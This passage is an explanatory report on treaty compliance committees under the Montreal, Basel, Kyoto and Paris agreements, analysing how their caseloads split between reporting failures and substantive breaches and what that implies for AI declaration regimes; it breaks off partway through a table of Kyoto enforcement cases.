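# Reporting failures in the caseload of environmental compliance committees, and what they imply for AI declarations

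## What do environmental compliance committees do, and what counts as a case?

An environmental compliance committee is a standing body that the parties to a treaty set up to deal with parties that do not meet their obligations. A party is a state, or the European Union, that has accepted the treaty as binding. The committees have between ten and twenty members. They rely mostly on what governments report about themselves, ask for explanations when something looks wrong, and recommend help or, much less often, penalties. Lawyers call the committees' rules a non-compliance procedure.

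The four committees that matter here belong to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer; the Basel Convention of 1989, on trade in hazardous waste; the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for industrialised countries; and the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each party submits its own climate plan. A common claim is that most of their cases concern late, missing or flawed reports, and few concern exceeded limits. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, noted that most analysts of the Montreal committee had already made this claim informally, and he counted lines in the committee's meeting reports to check it. The claim matters for artificial intelligence because some proposed AI agreements would rely on declarations, in which states or developers report what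 models they have trained and what computing hardware they hold. Whether the claim is true depends partly on what counts as a case.

### Why treaties created the procedures

International law already allowed a state injured by a broken treaty to pursue the offender through negotiation, arbitration or a court. All recent environmental treaties contained clauses for this when Victor wrote, but he found that nobody had ever invoked them in a multilateral environmental agreement, despite many known breaches. Part of the reason is that a formal dispute is an accusation by one government against another. Formal disputes also suit injuries between two states better than collective ones. When a country uses too much of an ozone-depleting chemical, the harm spreads over the whole world, so no single state has much cause to sue. A few governments, chiefly the United States in wildlife agreements, have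 enforced treaties on their own, but only a powerful state can do that.

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators expected breaches. Late in the talks, the United States proposed an elaborate procedure for handling them, which some European delegates saw as a tactic to clutter the agenda. The 1987 text included only a short article that left the procedure to be decided later. A group of legal experts under Patrick Széll then drafted one. The parties adopted an interim version with a five-member committee in 1990 and the final version, with ten members, in 1992. In *Decision IV/5*, from the United Nations Environment Programme's archive, the parties also adopted an "indicative list" of measures: assistance (item A), cautions (item B) and suspension of rights and privileges under the treaty (item C).

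Norway and some others had wanted a tougher procedure, but several countries doubted that they could meet the Protocol's limits. The United States also became less supportive of a strong procedure because it did not want a finding against itself over payments to the Multilateral Fund, which pays for compliance in developing countries. Széll saw an inverse relation in the Protocol's history, with parties accepting only weak supervision because their substantive duties were strict. Victor's analysis supported that reading of the Montreal case, but he did not think other treaties had to follow the same pattern. He argued that demanding commitments often need strong compliance controls.

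The process that emerged is closer to case management than to a trial. Under UNEP's *Annex II* (1998), the revised text of the procedure, the committee seeks an "amicable solution" that respects the Protocol's requirements. According to UNEP's account of the meeting, one expert in the review that led to the revision described the fundamental purpose as bringing the party back to compliance. The Basel Convention's *Terms of reference* go further and describe a mechanism that is non-confrontational, preventive and non-binding. Both texts leave the dispute settlement clauses in force, so a government could in principle use the compliance procedure and dispute settlement at the same time.

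Kyoto's committee had stronger powers. It launched with twenty members and two branches, according to IEMA (2006), a British professional body for environmental managers. The facilitative branch gave advice and assistance, while the enforcement branch could decide the consequences for countries that missed their commitments. Klaus Toepfer, then head of UNEP, said the Protocol now had "teeth". The Paris Agreement moved away from that model, and its committee may not punish countries. The chapter *New Generation of Environmental Noncompliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* therefore classes the Montreal and Kyoto procedures as classical and the Paris procedure as a new type.

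| | Montreal Protocol | Basel Convention | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee created | 1990 (interim), 1992 (final) | 2002 | 2005, launched 2006 | 2015, rules in 2018 |
| Main duty | Cut production and consumption of listed chemicals by set dates | Control cross-border movements of hazardous waste and manage the waste soundly | Keep emissions under a national limit (industrialised countries) | Submit a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate plan, every five years |
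| Reporting duty | Baseline data, then annual data | Annual national report | Annual emissions inventory, periodic national communication | Biennial transparency report (BTR) |
| Triggers: who or what can start a case | Another party; the party itself; the secretariat | The party itself; a directly involved party; the secretariat, on two duties only | Expert review teams; the party itself; another party | The party itself; the committee, when a required document is missing; with the party's consent, persistent inconsistencies in its reports |
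| Strongest response | Suspension of treaty rights, including trade | Cautionary statement | Suspension from emissions trading; a penalty deduction from the next period's allowance | Published findings of fact |

The trigger rules in the table affect any later count of cases. For example, the Basel secretariat can refer a party to the committee only over the naming of national authorities and contact points or over the annual report, so it cannot refer a party for mishandling waste.

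### How a case moves

The Montreal procedure is the oldest and best documented. Its text is only 16 paragraphs long, and UNEP's *Primer for Members* (2024) warns new members that much of the practice is based on custom and precedent. A typical case still goes through recognisable stages.

A case starts with a reporting deadline. Every party must report data each year on the chemicals it produced, imported and exported. A party that joins the treaty or one of its amendments must also report baseline data within six months. These are the figures for past years that are used to set its later limits. The secretariat, a small permanent staff, compiles the data, notes which parties have sent nothing, queries blank cells and compares each party's consumption with its limit. Consumption is calculated as production plus imports minus exports.

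If something is wrong, the secretariat writes to the government. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) describes how this happened with Cabo Verde. The country reported that in 2024 it consumed nearly three times its permitted amount of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that the Protocol has controlled since its Kigali Amendment because they warm the climate. The secretariat wrote on 17 April 2026, sent a reminder on 17 June and received no reply. Under the procedure, a party has three months to respond, or longer if circumstances require. Many matters end at this stage because the government finds a mistake and sends new figures.

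The rest go to the committee, which meets twice a year. It may invite the government to explain itself. Committee members whose countries are under discussion do not help draft the outcome. In July 2026 the committee recommended that Cabo Verde provide a clarification and, if appropriate, a plan for returning to compliance, preferably by 15 September.

The committee can only make recommendations. The Meeting of the Parties, the annual assembly of all the treaty's members, takes the formal decision. It may declare a party in non-compliance, set a timetable of declining limits, and warn that stricter measures may follow. The parties first went as far as item C in 2025, when they suspended trade in one class of chemicals with North Korea.

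### Reporting failures and substantive breaches

A reporting failure is a required report that is late, missing, incomplete or wrong, or a national reporting system that does not meet the rules. By July 2026, for example, Armenia had still not sent its data for 2024. A substantive breach is a failure to do what the treaty exists to make countries do. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, for example, consumed HFCs equivalent to 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, against a limit of 25,280 tonnes.

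Reporting failures differ a good deal among themselves, and they fall into five classes:

- Late: the report arrives after the deadline. The Comoros, Iceland and Sao Tome and Principe all sent their 2024 data only after the parties had declared them in non-compliance.
- Missing: no report has arrived, as with Armenia.
- Incomplete: the report leaves out something it should contain, such as one of several baseline years.
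- Inaccurate: the report is there and looks complete, but the figures are wrong. Zambia had entered refrigerant mixtures and then entered their components again.
- Defective national system: the arrangements that produce the figures fall short of the rules. The Kyoto Protocol made this a separate obligation, so a country could breach it even when its inventory had arrived on time.

Anyone can identify a late or missing report by checking the deadline. Finding an incomplete one requires reading the form, and even then a blank is ambiguous. Eight parties left cells empty in their 2024 data, and when the secretariat asked, all eight said they had meant zero. To detect an inaccurate figure, the secretariat needs something to compare it with, such as customs records, a trading partner's data or the party's figures for other years, which can show an implausible jump.

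A case can move between the two main categories while it is open. Zambia first came before the committee for apparently exceeding its HFC limit. After it removed duplicates from its data and checked the result against its revenue authority's import records, its total was under the limit, so what had looked like a substantive breach was an inaccurate report. The reverse can also happen, because a missing report may conceal an exceeded limit that nobody outside the government can detect until the data arrive.

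Two kinds of business fit neither category cleanly. One is the baseline revision, in which a party asks to change the past figures used to set its limits. The party thereby concedes that an earlier report was inaccurate, and the revision changes how much it may lawfully consume. Belize had applied the wrong unit conversions and asked to cut its figure for 2021 from 1,137,903 tonnes to 112,035, which would lower its own limit. Mali, already over its limit, asked for a baseline 273.5 per cent higher. Morocco and Bosnia and Herzegovina had both appeared to exceed their limits until the parties accepted new baselines for them, which brought them into compliance without any reduction in consumption. The committee therefore wants evidence such as invoices, customs papers or survey reports, and it asked Mali to provide more.

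Licensing notifications are also hard to classify. Parties to the Kigali Amendment must set up a licensing system for trade in HFCs and tell the secretariat that they have done so. San Marino's deadline was 18 July 2021, and five years later it had not notified the secretariat. It may have a system that it hasn't reported, or it may have none. Djibouti's case is clearer because its government has explained that its licensing decree is still a draft. Djibouti therefore lacks a required control on trade, which is more than a reporting failure, although it has not exceeded any limit.

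### Why the unit of counting matters

The share of a committee's work that concerns reporting depends on what one counts. The report of the Montreal committee's July 2026 meeting has 73 numbered paragraphs on compliance matters, and seven of them (about 10 per cent) deal with late or missing data. Two of the thirteen recommendations (15 per cent) do too, but one of those two covers six countries. If each problem in each country counts as one item, the recommendations contain twenty items, and seven of them (35 per cent) are reporting failures. The committee also sent three draft decisions to the Meeting of the Parties, none of which concerned a reporting failure.

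The figures depend as much on how cases are classified as on the unit counted. If baseline revisions count as reporting failures because they correct wrong data, the share of recommendations rises from 15 to 46 per cent and the share of items from 35 to 55 per cent. Even the narrower count, which leaves these revisions out, requires a judgement about Kazakhstan. The committee asked Kazakhstan for 2025 data to check an existing phase-out plan, and the figures above treat that request as part of a substantive case.

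Each unit of counting distorts the caseload in its own way. Agenda time shows what delegates talked about. Victor measured it by sorting the lines of meeting reports into data and non-data matters. At the July 1994 meeting, 461 of 593 lines went to general discussion of data, largely because of a long debate over how to classify developing countries and what to do when a country wants to correct its figures. A count of countries would have missed almost all of that. Recommendations group parties whose problems are alike, as missing reports usually are. Formal findings carry the most legal weight, but they leave out every matter resolved by a letter or a corrected spreadsheet, and they depend on the time of year. The parties had declared four countries in non-compliance over missing data at their 2025 meeting, so the absence of such a decision from the July 2026 drafts is weak evidence about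 the year as a whole.

Counting cases is harder across treaties. Kyoto's formal unit is the "question of implementation", a compliance problem officially submitted to the committee. The UNFCCC, the climate convention whose secretariat also serves Kyoto, lists twelve entries for the enforcement branch, with Ukraine appearing twice, and one for the facilitative branch, under the heading "Several Parties". The Basel Convention's *Overview and Mandate* describes two mandates for its committee, one for specific submissions about individual parties and one for general issues. Under the general mandate, the committee has graded parties' reporting performance year by year. A count of submissions would therefore miss a large part of its work on reports, but if each graded party counted as a case, those cases would far outnumber all others.

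From here on, a case means one party and one obligation, counted once however many meetings it takes up. Each case is classified by the failure that brought it to the committee. However, if the committee later accepts that an apparent breach was a data error, the case counts as an inaccurate report. A request for data or a plan that follows from an earlier breach is counted under that breach. Baseline revisions and licensing notifications are two separate categories and count toward neither total. Where only counts of lines, recommendations or formal findings are available, the text states the unit, and figures in different units are never added together.

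## What has the Montreal Protocol committee handled since 1990?

The Montreal committee's caseload has changed twice since 1990. Until 1994 it dealt mostly with governments that had failed to send data. In 1995 it turned to countries that expected to miss the deadlines for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2024 and 2025 more than half of its recommendations concerned requests to change old figures, and few concerned missing reports.

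### The first twelve meetings

The best evidence on the early years is Victor's count of lines, which covers the committee's first twelve meetings, from December 1990 to December 1995, and leaves out procedural matters such as the election of officers. Victor classified each line as data or other matters, and as general or arising from a particular country's situation. The "data" category was broad and included debates about tying aid to full reporting as well as complaints about missing reports.

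Added up by year, his figures come out as follows:

| Year | Meetings | Lines coded | Lines on data | Lines on particular countries | Of these, on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 | 1–2 | 76 | 76 (100%) | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| 1992 | 3–4 | 364 | 275 (76%) | 42 | 32 (76%) |
| 1993 | 5–7 | 432 | 395 (91%) | 180 | 146 (81%) |
| 1994 | 8–9 | 893 | 743 (83%) | 287 | 147 (51%) |
| 1995 | 10–12 | 1,070 | 345 (32%) | 860 | 184 (21%) |

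Data matters took up 1,489 of the 1,765 lines (84 per cent) at the first nine meetings, but 345 of 1,070 (32 per cent) at the three meetings of 1995. The long debate of July 1994 barely affects the early figure, which is still 83 per cent without that meeting.

The two columns on particular countries are closer to a count of cases, and they give a weaker result. At the first nine meetings, 329 of the 513 lines in these columns (64 per cent) concerned data. Much of the data discussion outside these columns came from a status report that the secretariat presented at nearly every meeting, which mentioned countries mainly in lists. By 1994 the committee was already dividing its discussion of individual countries about equally between data and other problems.

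The method has weaknesses. One person did all the coding, and a long passage in a report isn't necessarily important. Victor also had to scale up the figures for one meeting by 25 per cent because its report used a smaller font. These weaknesses couldn't plausibly account for a fall from 84 to 32 per cent.

### Why the work changed in 1995

The treaty's timetable explains most of the change. Industrialised countries had to stop consuming halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, by 1994, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and two industrial solvents by 1996. Developing countries had ten more years for the main chemicals. Countries therefore had few strict limits to exceed in the committee's first years.

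In April 1992 the committee noted that no party had exceeded a limit, according to the data that parties had reported. But those data were incomplete. UNEP's list of the committee's recommendations shows that, as of the same meeting, 24 parties outside the developing-country group had sent complete data for 1990 and 12 had not. Only 8 of the 28 developing countries that owed data had sent all of it.

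The first formal submissions came in 1995. Russia told the other parties that it, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine could not meet the 1996 deadline, and asked for five more years. Russia had meant to put the request directly to the Meeting of the Parties, but it went first to the committee, which treated it as five countries reporting themselves. According to their own data, none of the five had yet broken a limit. Even so, their cases filled 600 of the 1,070 lines that Victor coded for that year.

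The committee considered the five countries separately. It accepted Poland's assurance that it would probably comply and put off any action on Bulgaria. It asked Belarus, Russia and Ukraine for detailed plans. These three did not qualify for the Protocol's Multilateral Fund, so the money for their projects had to come from the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund. The Facility waited for the committee's view of each plan before approving more projects, which gave the committee a good deal of influence. In 1996 the committee noted that Belarus and Ukraine were in non-compliance but had taken important steps towards meeting the limits.

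Victor found that in these early cases, the secretariat and the committee itself had raised virtually all the data problems, while the countries concerned had raised all the problems with meeting limits. Those countries wanted money, advice or leniency. A government that wanted none of these could keep quiet, and illegal trade never reached the committee's agenda. The line counts are therefore a poor guide to how often countries exceeded their limits.

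### What made governments report

By 1994, 51 developing countries and nine others had overdue baseline data. Poverty only partly explained the delays. Italy had severe bureaucratic problems in preparing its reports, and the European Community struggled to track trade among its members. The Soviet Union had sent a single set of figures that included Ukraine and Belarus, which were separate parties.

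The reporting gaps also affected who paid for the treaty. A country got the ten-year delay and access to the Multilateral Fund only if it counted as developing and consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person. Without consumption data, the secretariat had to estimate which countries qualified.

The committee's mildest measure was an invitation to explain. In November 1993 it invited nine parties that had persistently failed to report, and six attended. Belarus, Iran, Syria and Ukraine brought their data or sent it shortly before the meeting. The Maldives also sent its data shortly before the meeting but did not attend, and neither did Togo or Trinidad and Tobago. In October 1994 the committee invited seven parties. Algeria, Iran and Syria said they had recently sent the data, Antigua and Barbuda and the Central African Republic offered timetables, and Lebanon and Swaziland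 did not attend.

Eight of the sixteen invitations had produced data by the time of the meeting. Victor thought the invitations worked by setting a deadline. This is plausible, but some of the invited countries were running data-collection projects at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Iran and Syria needed a second invitation within a year of answering the first.

Victor judged that money had a much greater influence in developing countries. The Multilateral Fund paid for national programmes that usually included a study of past consumption, often by outside consultants. By the time he wrote, every developing country with a long-standing programme had reported its baseline data. Most countries that missed the deadline did eventually report. In 1995, fifteen parties, all developing countries, were still more than two years late with baseline data for the main chemicals,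 but only three of them had been that late in 1994.

Annual reports did not improve in the same way. In 1994 a third of parties had not sent their 1992 data, and in 1995 about half had not sent their 1993 data. The committee identified one likely reason in August 1995, when it noted that consultants had done the initial data collection and that national ozone officers needed support. A project could produce a baseline without leaving behind an office that could report every year.

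As a third measure, the parties decided in 1994 that a country provisionally treated as developing would lose that status if it did not report its baseline data within one year of the Fund approving its national programme and money to strengthen its institutions. Mauritania was the first country to face this penalty. According to UNEP, the committee had the secretariat write to the Mauritanian government in August 1995 to explain the rule. In December it recommended that the parties cut off Mauritania's aid until the data arrived. Mauritania sent the data within days, while the parties were considering the draft decision, and they withdrew it.

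This is the clearest success in the early record, though it is a single case. The threat covered only baseline data and could not work on a country that received no aid. Victor thought the threat probably deterred other countries but could not prove it. He suggested extending it to annual data, with a grace period of two or three years, and warned that using it heavily might drive developing countries out of the treaty.

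The effect on Mauritania did not last. In July 2026 it was one of six parties that had missed the deadline for baseline data on HFCs, along with Azerbaijan, the Central African Republic, Nepal, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Saudi Arabia. The Central African Republic had also explained itself to the committee in 1994. This time the committee urged all six to report and to work with the Fund's agencies where appropriate, but did not threaten their status.

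### Missing figures and wrong figures

Invitations, paid projects and threats were all responses to missing reports. In the early 1990s the committee did not check whether submitted reports were accurate. The secretariat checked whether incoming figures were reasonable and wrote to the government if they weren't, but its reports to the committee covered only missing data. Victor found that neither the secretariat nor any party had formally challenged a reported figure, and that the committee had never used its power to check one. The Protocol also allowed governments to send estimates when they had no actual data.

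In 1995, Kuwait and Lebanon kept their developing-country status after their figures were revised. Both had reported consumption above the threshold of 0.3 kilograms per head. Kuwait then said its halon data contained a typographical error, while Lebanon challenged the United Nations population figure and supplied a different one. These changes brought both countries back below the threshold. In Lebanon's case, the committee agreed that the secretariat should use the best data available, but that the government supplying the data had the final say.

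At the July 1994 meeting, several committee members argued for rules on data corrections because they sensed that figures were being adjusted to keep a country under the threshold. Many observers also privately doubted Russia's data but had no independent means of checking it.

The committee took some first steps towards cross-checking. In August 1995 it recommended that the secretariat be allowed to question a party's data if they constantly disagreed with the figures in its national programme. In 1996 it asked for a wider comparison of data reported to the Fund's agencies with data reported under the treaty.

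This comparison is still difficult thirty years later. The Fund's staff told the committee in July 2026 that countries report refrigerant mixtures differently in the two systems. Trade records offer another check, since one country's export should be another's import. UNEP reported that exporters named the destination for 99 per cent of their exports in 2024, but importers named the source for only 72 per cent of their imports, so the other 28 per cent had no named exporter to check against.

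### Recommendations from 1992 to 2026

Victor's count ends in 1995. UNEP's list allows a comparison of his period with recent years, but it uses a different unit from his count. Each entry is a recommendation or similar conclusion by the committee.

Each entry in the count below falls into one class, according to its main subject. "Missing reports" covers annual or baseline data that are late, absent or incomplete. "Limits and plans" covers limits that a party has exceeded or expects to exceed, and follow-up on plans to return to compliance, including requests for the data needed to check those plans. "Corrections" covers requests to change baselines and, in 1995, other disputes over reported figures. "Other" covers procedure, the classification of countries, dealings with states outside the treaty and general rules. The figures for July 2026 come from the meeting report.

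| Period | Entries | Missing reports | Limits and plans | Corrections | Licensing | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1995 | 24 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 2024 | 23 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 32 | 2 | 10 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| July 2026 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

These periods come from early and late in the committee's history and leave out the years when developing countries' own CFC deadlines fell due, so they cannot show a continuous trend.

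The committee's 75th meeting, in 2025, produced 17 recommendations. Eight concerned baseline changes, seven concerned limits or plans (those on Israel, Libya, Mali, North Korea, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan and Zambia), one concerned licensing and one concerned missing annual data. Missing reports therefore accounted for 6 per cent of the recommendations, but that one recommendation covered four countries (Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe), while Guinea and Bosnia and Herzegovina each had two baseline recommendations to themselves.

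Counting parties instead of recommendations removes that distortion. In the next table each party counts once per column in each period:

| Period | Missing reports | Limits and plans | Baseline changes | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 2025 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| July 2026 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

These figures only partly support the common claim about reporting failures. Missing reports outnumbered problems with limits by three to one in 2024, but problems with limits were more common in 2025, and the two were nearly level in July 2026. Zambia's apparent breach in the 2025 figures turned out to be an inaccurate report. Counting it as a reporting failure gives six reporting failures and seven problems with limits for that year. Two of those seven, Libya and Kazakhstan, were on the agenda because of plans that dated from earlier breaches, and Libya had by then returned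 to compliance with its limits.

Reporting failures, including baseline changes, made up 70 per cent of the committee's recommendations in 2024 and 59 per cent in 2025. They do not dominate the recent record if baseline changes are excluded.

Missing reports matter less than they once did because almost every party now reports. By July 2026 every party had sent annual data for every year up to 2023, and all but Armenia had done so for 2024. The three parties whose reports were overdue in 2025, the Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe, later sent data showing they were within their limits, which suggests they were not hiding a breach.

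The large number of baseline changes has a different cause. Each time the parties bring a new group of chemicals under the Protocol, countries must establish their past consumption of those chemicals. For many developing countries, the HFC baseline depends on data for 2020 to 2022, and their first HFC limits applied in 2024. From then on, a mistake in the old figures affected how much refrigerant a country could import.

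The committee examines these requests more closely than it examined corrections in 1995. Under rules the parties adopted in 2003, a government must explain why the old figure was wrong and why the new one is right, and supply supporting documents. At its second meeting of 2024, the committee found nine requests insufficient. At its next meeting it endorsed seven of them, from Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Nigeria, Niue, Tuvalu and Vanuatu. Asking for evidence delayed most of these changes but did not prevent them, as one would expect if the errors were genuine.

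Other governments have found it harder to produce the evidence. Armenia wants its HFC baseline raised by 56 per cent, but the committee has found its documents insufficient at four meetings in a row. Armenia's representative acknowledged gaps in the records and difficulty monitoring online purchases. A separate verification of the country's consumption, due in 2027, will now cover the baseline years. Somalia wants its 2022 figure raised by 172 per cent, but its intelligence agency keeps some of the import records and the government has struggled to obtain them. Mali supplied signed declarations from importers and said that the security situation had left it without invoices or customs papers.

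Two countries also worked from inaccurate baseline data for about fifteen years. In 2025 the committee endorsed new figures from Guinea for its 2009 and 2010 consumption of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an older group of refrigerants. At the same meeting, Bosnia and Herzegovina corrected its HCFC figure for 2009.

### Overruns that disappeared

Corrections also changed the number of breaches. From the 2024 data, the secretariat identified sixteen parties that appeared to have exceeded a limit or might have done so. By July 2026, UNEP reported, their cases stood as follows:

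| Outcome | Parties |
|---|---|
| The party corrected its annual data and was within its limit | Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia, Sri Lanka, Uganda, Zambia |
| A new baseline put the party within its limit | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Morocco |
| The reported overrun stood | Israel, North Korea, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan |
| Clarification or a baseline request was pending | Cabo Verde, Guinea, Mali |
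| The committee deferred the case because of a pandemic-related decision on baselines | Saint Lucia |

Half of the sixteen apparent overruns disappeared once the figures changed. The same was beginning to happen with the 2025 data, which only 113 parties had sent by mid-July. Of the eight parties that appeared to be over their limits, Eritrea, Panama and Zambia had already corrected their figures, while Argentina, Congo, Mali, Mongolia and the Solomon Islands still owed an explanation. It was the second year running that Eritrea and Zambia had corrected apparent overruns.

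Zambia's case had gone furthest before the mistake was found. Zambia had reported consumption equivalent to 857,857 tonnes of carbon dioxide against a limit of 699,513, and the Meeting of the Parties formally declared it in non-compliance in 2025. Zambia found the double counting when it reviewed its data in response to that decision. A formal finding of non-compliance under this procedure can therefore result solely from a clerical error in the party's own report.

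The figures suggest that most of the apparent breaches the secretariat noticed were reporting mistakes, but those cases are a selected group. A country that mistakenly reports too much consumption gets a letter and has a strong reason to look for the error. A country that mistakenly reports too little may appear to be within its limit, so neither the government nor the secretariat has as much reason to check. Undeclared production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, escaped the procedure in much this way. Corrections that remove a breach are therefore bound to be more common in the record than corrections that reveal one.

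Governments also benefit from correcting their reported data, so there is reason for caution even when their explanation is credible. The committee closed Zambia's case after the government had checked its own corrected figures. Belize's case is reassuring because the government reported an error whose correction will cut its own baseline by 67 per cent. The secretariat also reconciled Belize's data independently and reached the same amounts.

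### Overruns that stood

The four remaining cases were treated very differently from one another, although all of them rested on figures that the governments had reported themselves.

Israel reported that it had exceeded its limit on HCFC consumption in 2024. It consumed 4.33 tonnes, weighted by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer, against a limit of 1.60. An emergency order in November 2023 had lifted its import limits on HCFCs for critical security, defence and medical uses. Its consumption fell to 0.47 tonnes in 2025. The committee forwarded a draft decision that accepts Israel's plan and cautions it about the possible consequences of failing to comply again.

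Saint Vincent and the Grenadines first offered to return to compliance with its HFC limit by 2035. The parties found that too slow, and the country now proposes 2027. Its consumption in 2025 was within the limit, but import restrictions had made it hard to keep existing equipment running. The draft decision therefore allows it 36,002 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2026, well above its normal limit, while it puts new controls in place. Tajikistan exceeded its HFC limit by about 8 per cent in both 2023 and 2024 and had not yet submitted a plan. The committee asked for one by September 2026.

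North Korea's case lasted longer. In 2020 the parties accepted its plan to bring production and consumption of HCFCs back within the Protocol's limits by 2023. It slightly exceeded its 2021 targets, producing 24.81 weighted tonnes against a target of 24.80 and consuming 58.03 against 58.00. According to UNEP, the committee repeatedly asked for an explanation and did not get one. North Korea met its targets for 2022 but exceeded them in 2023, and in 2024 it exceeded the Protocol's limits.

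The parties had cautioned North Korea three times that they might suspend some of its rights. In 2025, decision XXXVII/12 suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other parties, the first use of item C. The suspension lasts until North Korea reports data showing it is back in compliance, or until the parties decide otherwise. Victor had described the 1995 restrictions on Russian exports as arguably the first substantial trade sanctions under the Protocol, but the 1995 decision was ambiguous and left room for some trade.

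The size of the overrun does not seem to have been decisive. Israel consumed 2.7 times its limit and received a caution, but it explained the breach and ended it within a year. North Korea kept exceeding its targets and did not answer requests for an explanation. It had also sometimes reported its data late, but by mid-2025 it had submitted everything it owed for 2023 and 2024, and the parties acted on the evidence in those reports.

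The suspension may have little practical effect. UNEP told the committee that no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021, and that only a few had reported small imports from it in 2025. North Korea called the suspension wholly unacceptable. It says it cannot return to compliance without foreign technology and money, which United Nations sanctions have blocked. The secretariat has no power over those sanctions.

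In July 2026 the committee urged North Korea to set up a reliable way to communicate, and asked the secretariat to look for other means, including help from a third party, if no adequate reply came within 60 days. It also asked for a summary of the sanctions and their likely effect on a new plan. North Korea had not yet sent its data for 2025, and without data that show compliance, the committee has no basis for recommending that the suspension end.

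## What did the Kyoto Protocol committee rule on?

The enforcement branch of the Kyoto committee has handled twelve cases. At least eight concerned national reports or the arrangements supporting them. One case, Liechtenstein's, concerned an emission target, but the problem was that a registry could not process enough emission units. Canada was the country most clearly expected to exceed its target, but the overrun never became a case because Canada left the Protocol before the committee could assess it.

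### From expert review to a ruling

The Protocol gave each industrialised country an emission allowance for 2008 to 2012, known as its assigned amount. The allowance consisted of units, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. After the period, a country had to retire (permanently take out of use) enough units to cover its emissions in order to meet its target. It could buy units from other countries, so emitting more than its original allowance was not in itself a breach.

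Each country also needed a national system to produce its annual emissions inventory, and a national registry, an electronic ledger of its units. Teams of outside experts reviewed the inventory, the system and the registry. If a team found an unresolved problem with a mandatory requirement, it could record a question of implementation in its report. The committee's bureau, made up of the chairs and vice-chairs of the two branches, then assigned the question to one of the branches.

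According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008), the enforcement branch can rule on emission targets, the rules on methods and reporting, and the conditions for trading. It first checks that a question rests on sufficient evidence, is not trivial and is based on the Protocol's requirements. The country can submit written arguments and ask for a hearing, and the branch can consult experts. The branch then adopts a preliminary finding, gives the country another chance to respond, and makes a final decision. UNFCCC explains that a country can appeal only a decision about its emission target, and only if the branch denied it due process, so it cannot appeal a ruling on reporting.

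Countries could also report themselves, but none had done so by mid-2017, according to UNFCCC's *Experience of the facilitative branch of the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee* (2017). In the Montreal committee's early years, countries that wanted money or leniency raised all the problems with meeting limits. Kyoto's enforcement branch could impose penalties but not offer aid, which probably explains much of the difference.

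### Why a weak inventory had a price

A country that undercounts its emissions will seem to have spare units, and if it sells them, the buyer can emit more without any real reduction to offset it. This is why Klaus Toepfer linked the new committee to the credibility of the emissions trading markets, as IEMA's *Compliance body set up for Kyoto Protocol on reducing greenhouse gases* (2006) reported.

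The Protocol therefore required countries to have a sound national system and a working registry in order to use its three market mechanisms: emissions trading between countries, joint implementation (credits from projects in other industrialised countries) and the clean development mechanism (credits from projects in developing countries). If the enforcement branch found that a country did not meet these requirements, it declared the country in non-compliance and required a plan within three months. It also suspended the country's eligibility for all three mechanisms until the problem was solved, which the Paris Agreement's committee has no power to do.

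At least five countries lost their eligibility in this way. The suspension lasted about five months for Ukraine, seven for Greece, ten for Lithuania, ten and a half for Romania and twenty-six for Croatia.

It is less clear how much suspension itself led countries to fix their problems. Ukraine asked for its eligibility back in January 2012, before it had carried out all the measures in its plan, so it evidently valued access to the market. But Slovakia, which the branch found in non-compliance but did not suspend, submitted its plan after 35 days, sooner than four countries that were suspended: Ukraine (57 days), Romania (68), Greece (90) and Lithuania (97). This suggests that countries cared about a formal finding even when it did not restrict their trading, though the evidence is weak because Slovakia also had a smaller problem to fix.

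### The twelve cases

UNFCCC lists the enforcement branch's cases by country without describing them. Most of the dates and outcomes below come from the committee's annual reports, including the 2009 draft and the 2012 edition of UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties*. The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Romania under the Kyoto Protocol* and *Non-compliance Procedure of Monaco under the Kyoto Protocol* add details on those two cases.

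| Party | Date | Issue | Outcome | Class of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | December 2007 to November 2008 | National system unstable while staff and contractors changed | Non-compliance and loss of eligibility, April 2008; eligibility restored, November 2008 | Defective national system |
| Canada | April to June 2008 | No national registry at the time of the review | Case dropped once the registry existed | Defective national system (registry) |
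| Croatia | August 2009 to February 2012 | Calculation of its emission allowance and reserve | Non-compliance, November 2009; eligibility restored after Croatia accepted the reviewers' figures | Baseline dispute (counted separately) |
| Bulgaria | Between 2009 and 2011 | National system | Defects repaired | Defective national system |
| Romania | May 2011 to July 2012 | National system not fully working | Non-compliance and loss of eligibility, August 2011; eligibility restored, July 2012 | Defective national system |
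| Ukraine (first case) | 2011 to March 2012 | National system | Non-compliance and loss of eligibility, October 2011; eligibility restored, March 2012 | Defective national system |
| Lithuania | 2011 to October 2012 | National system | Non-compliance and loss of eligibility, December 2011; eligibility restored, October 2012 | Defective national system |
| Slovakia | From May 2012 | National system partly impaired; disputed emission estimates | Non-compliance without loss of eligibility, August 2012; plan accepted, October 2012 | Defective national system |
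| Ukraine (second case) | 2016 | Not given in the list | Final decision, September 2016 | Unclassified |
| Monaco | March to November 2018 | Significant delays in inventory reports | Final decision, August 2018; plan assessed, November 2018 | Late reports |
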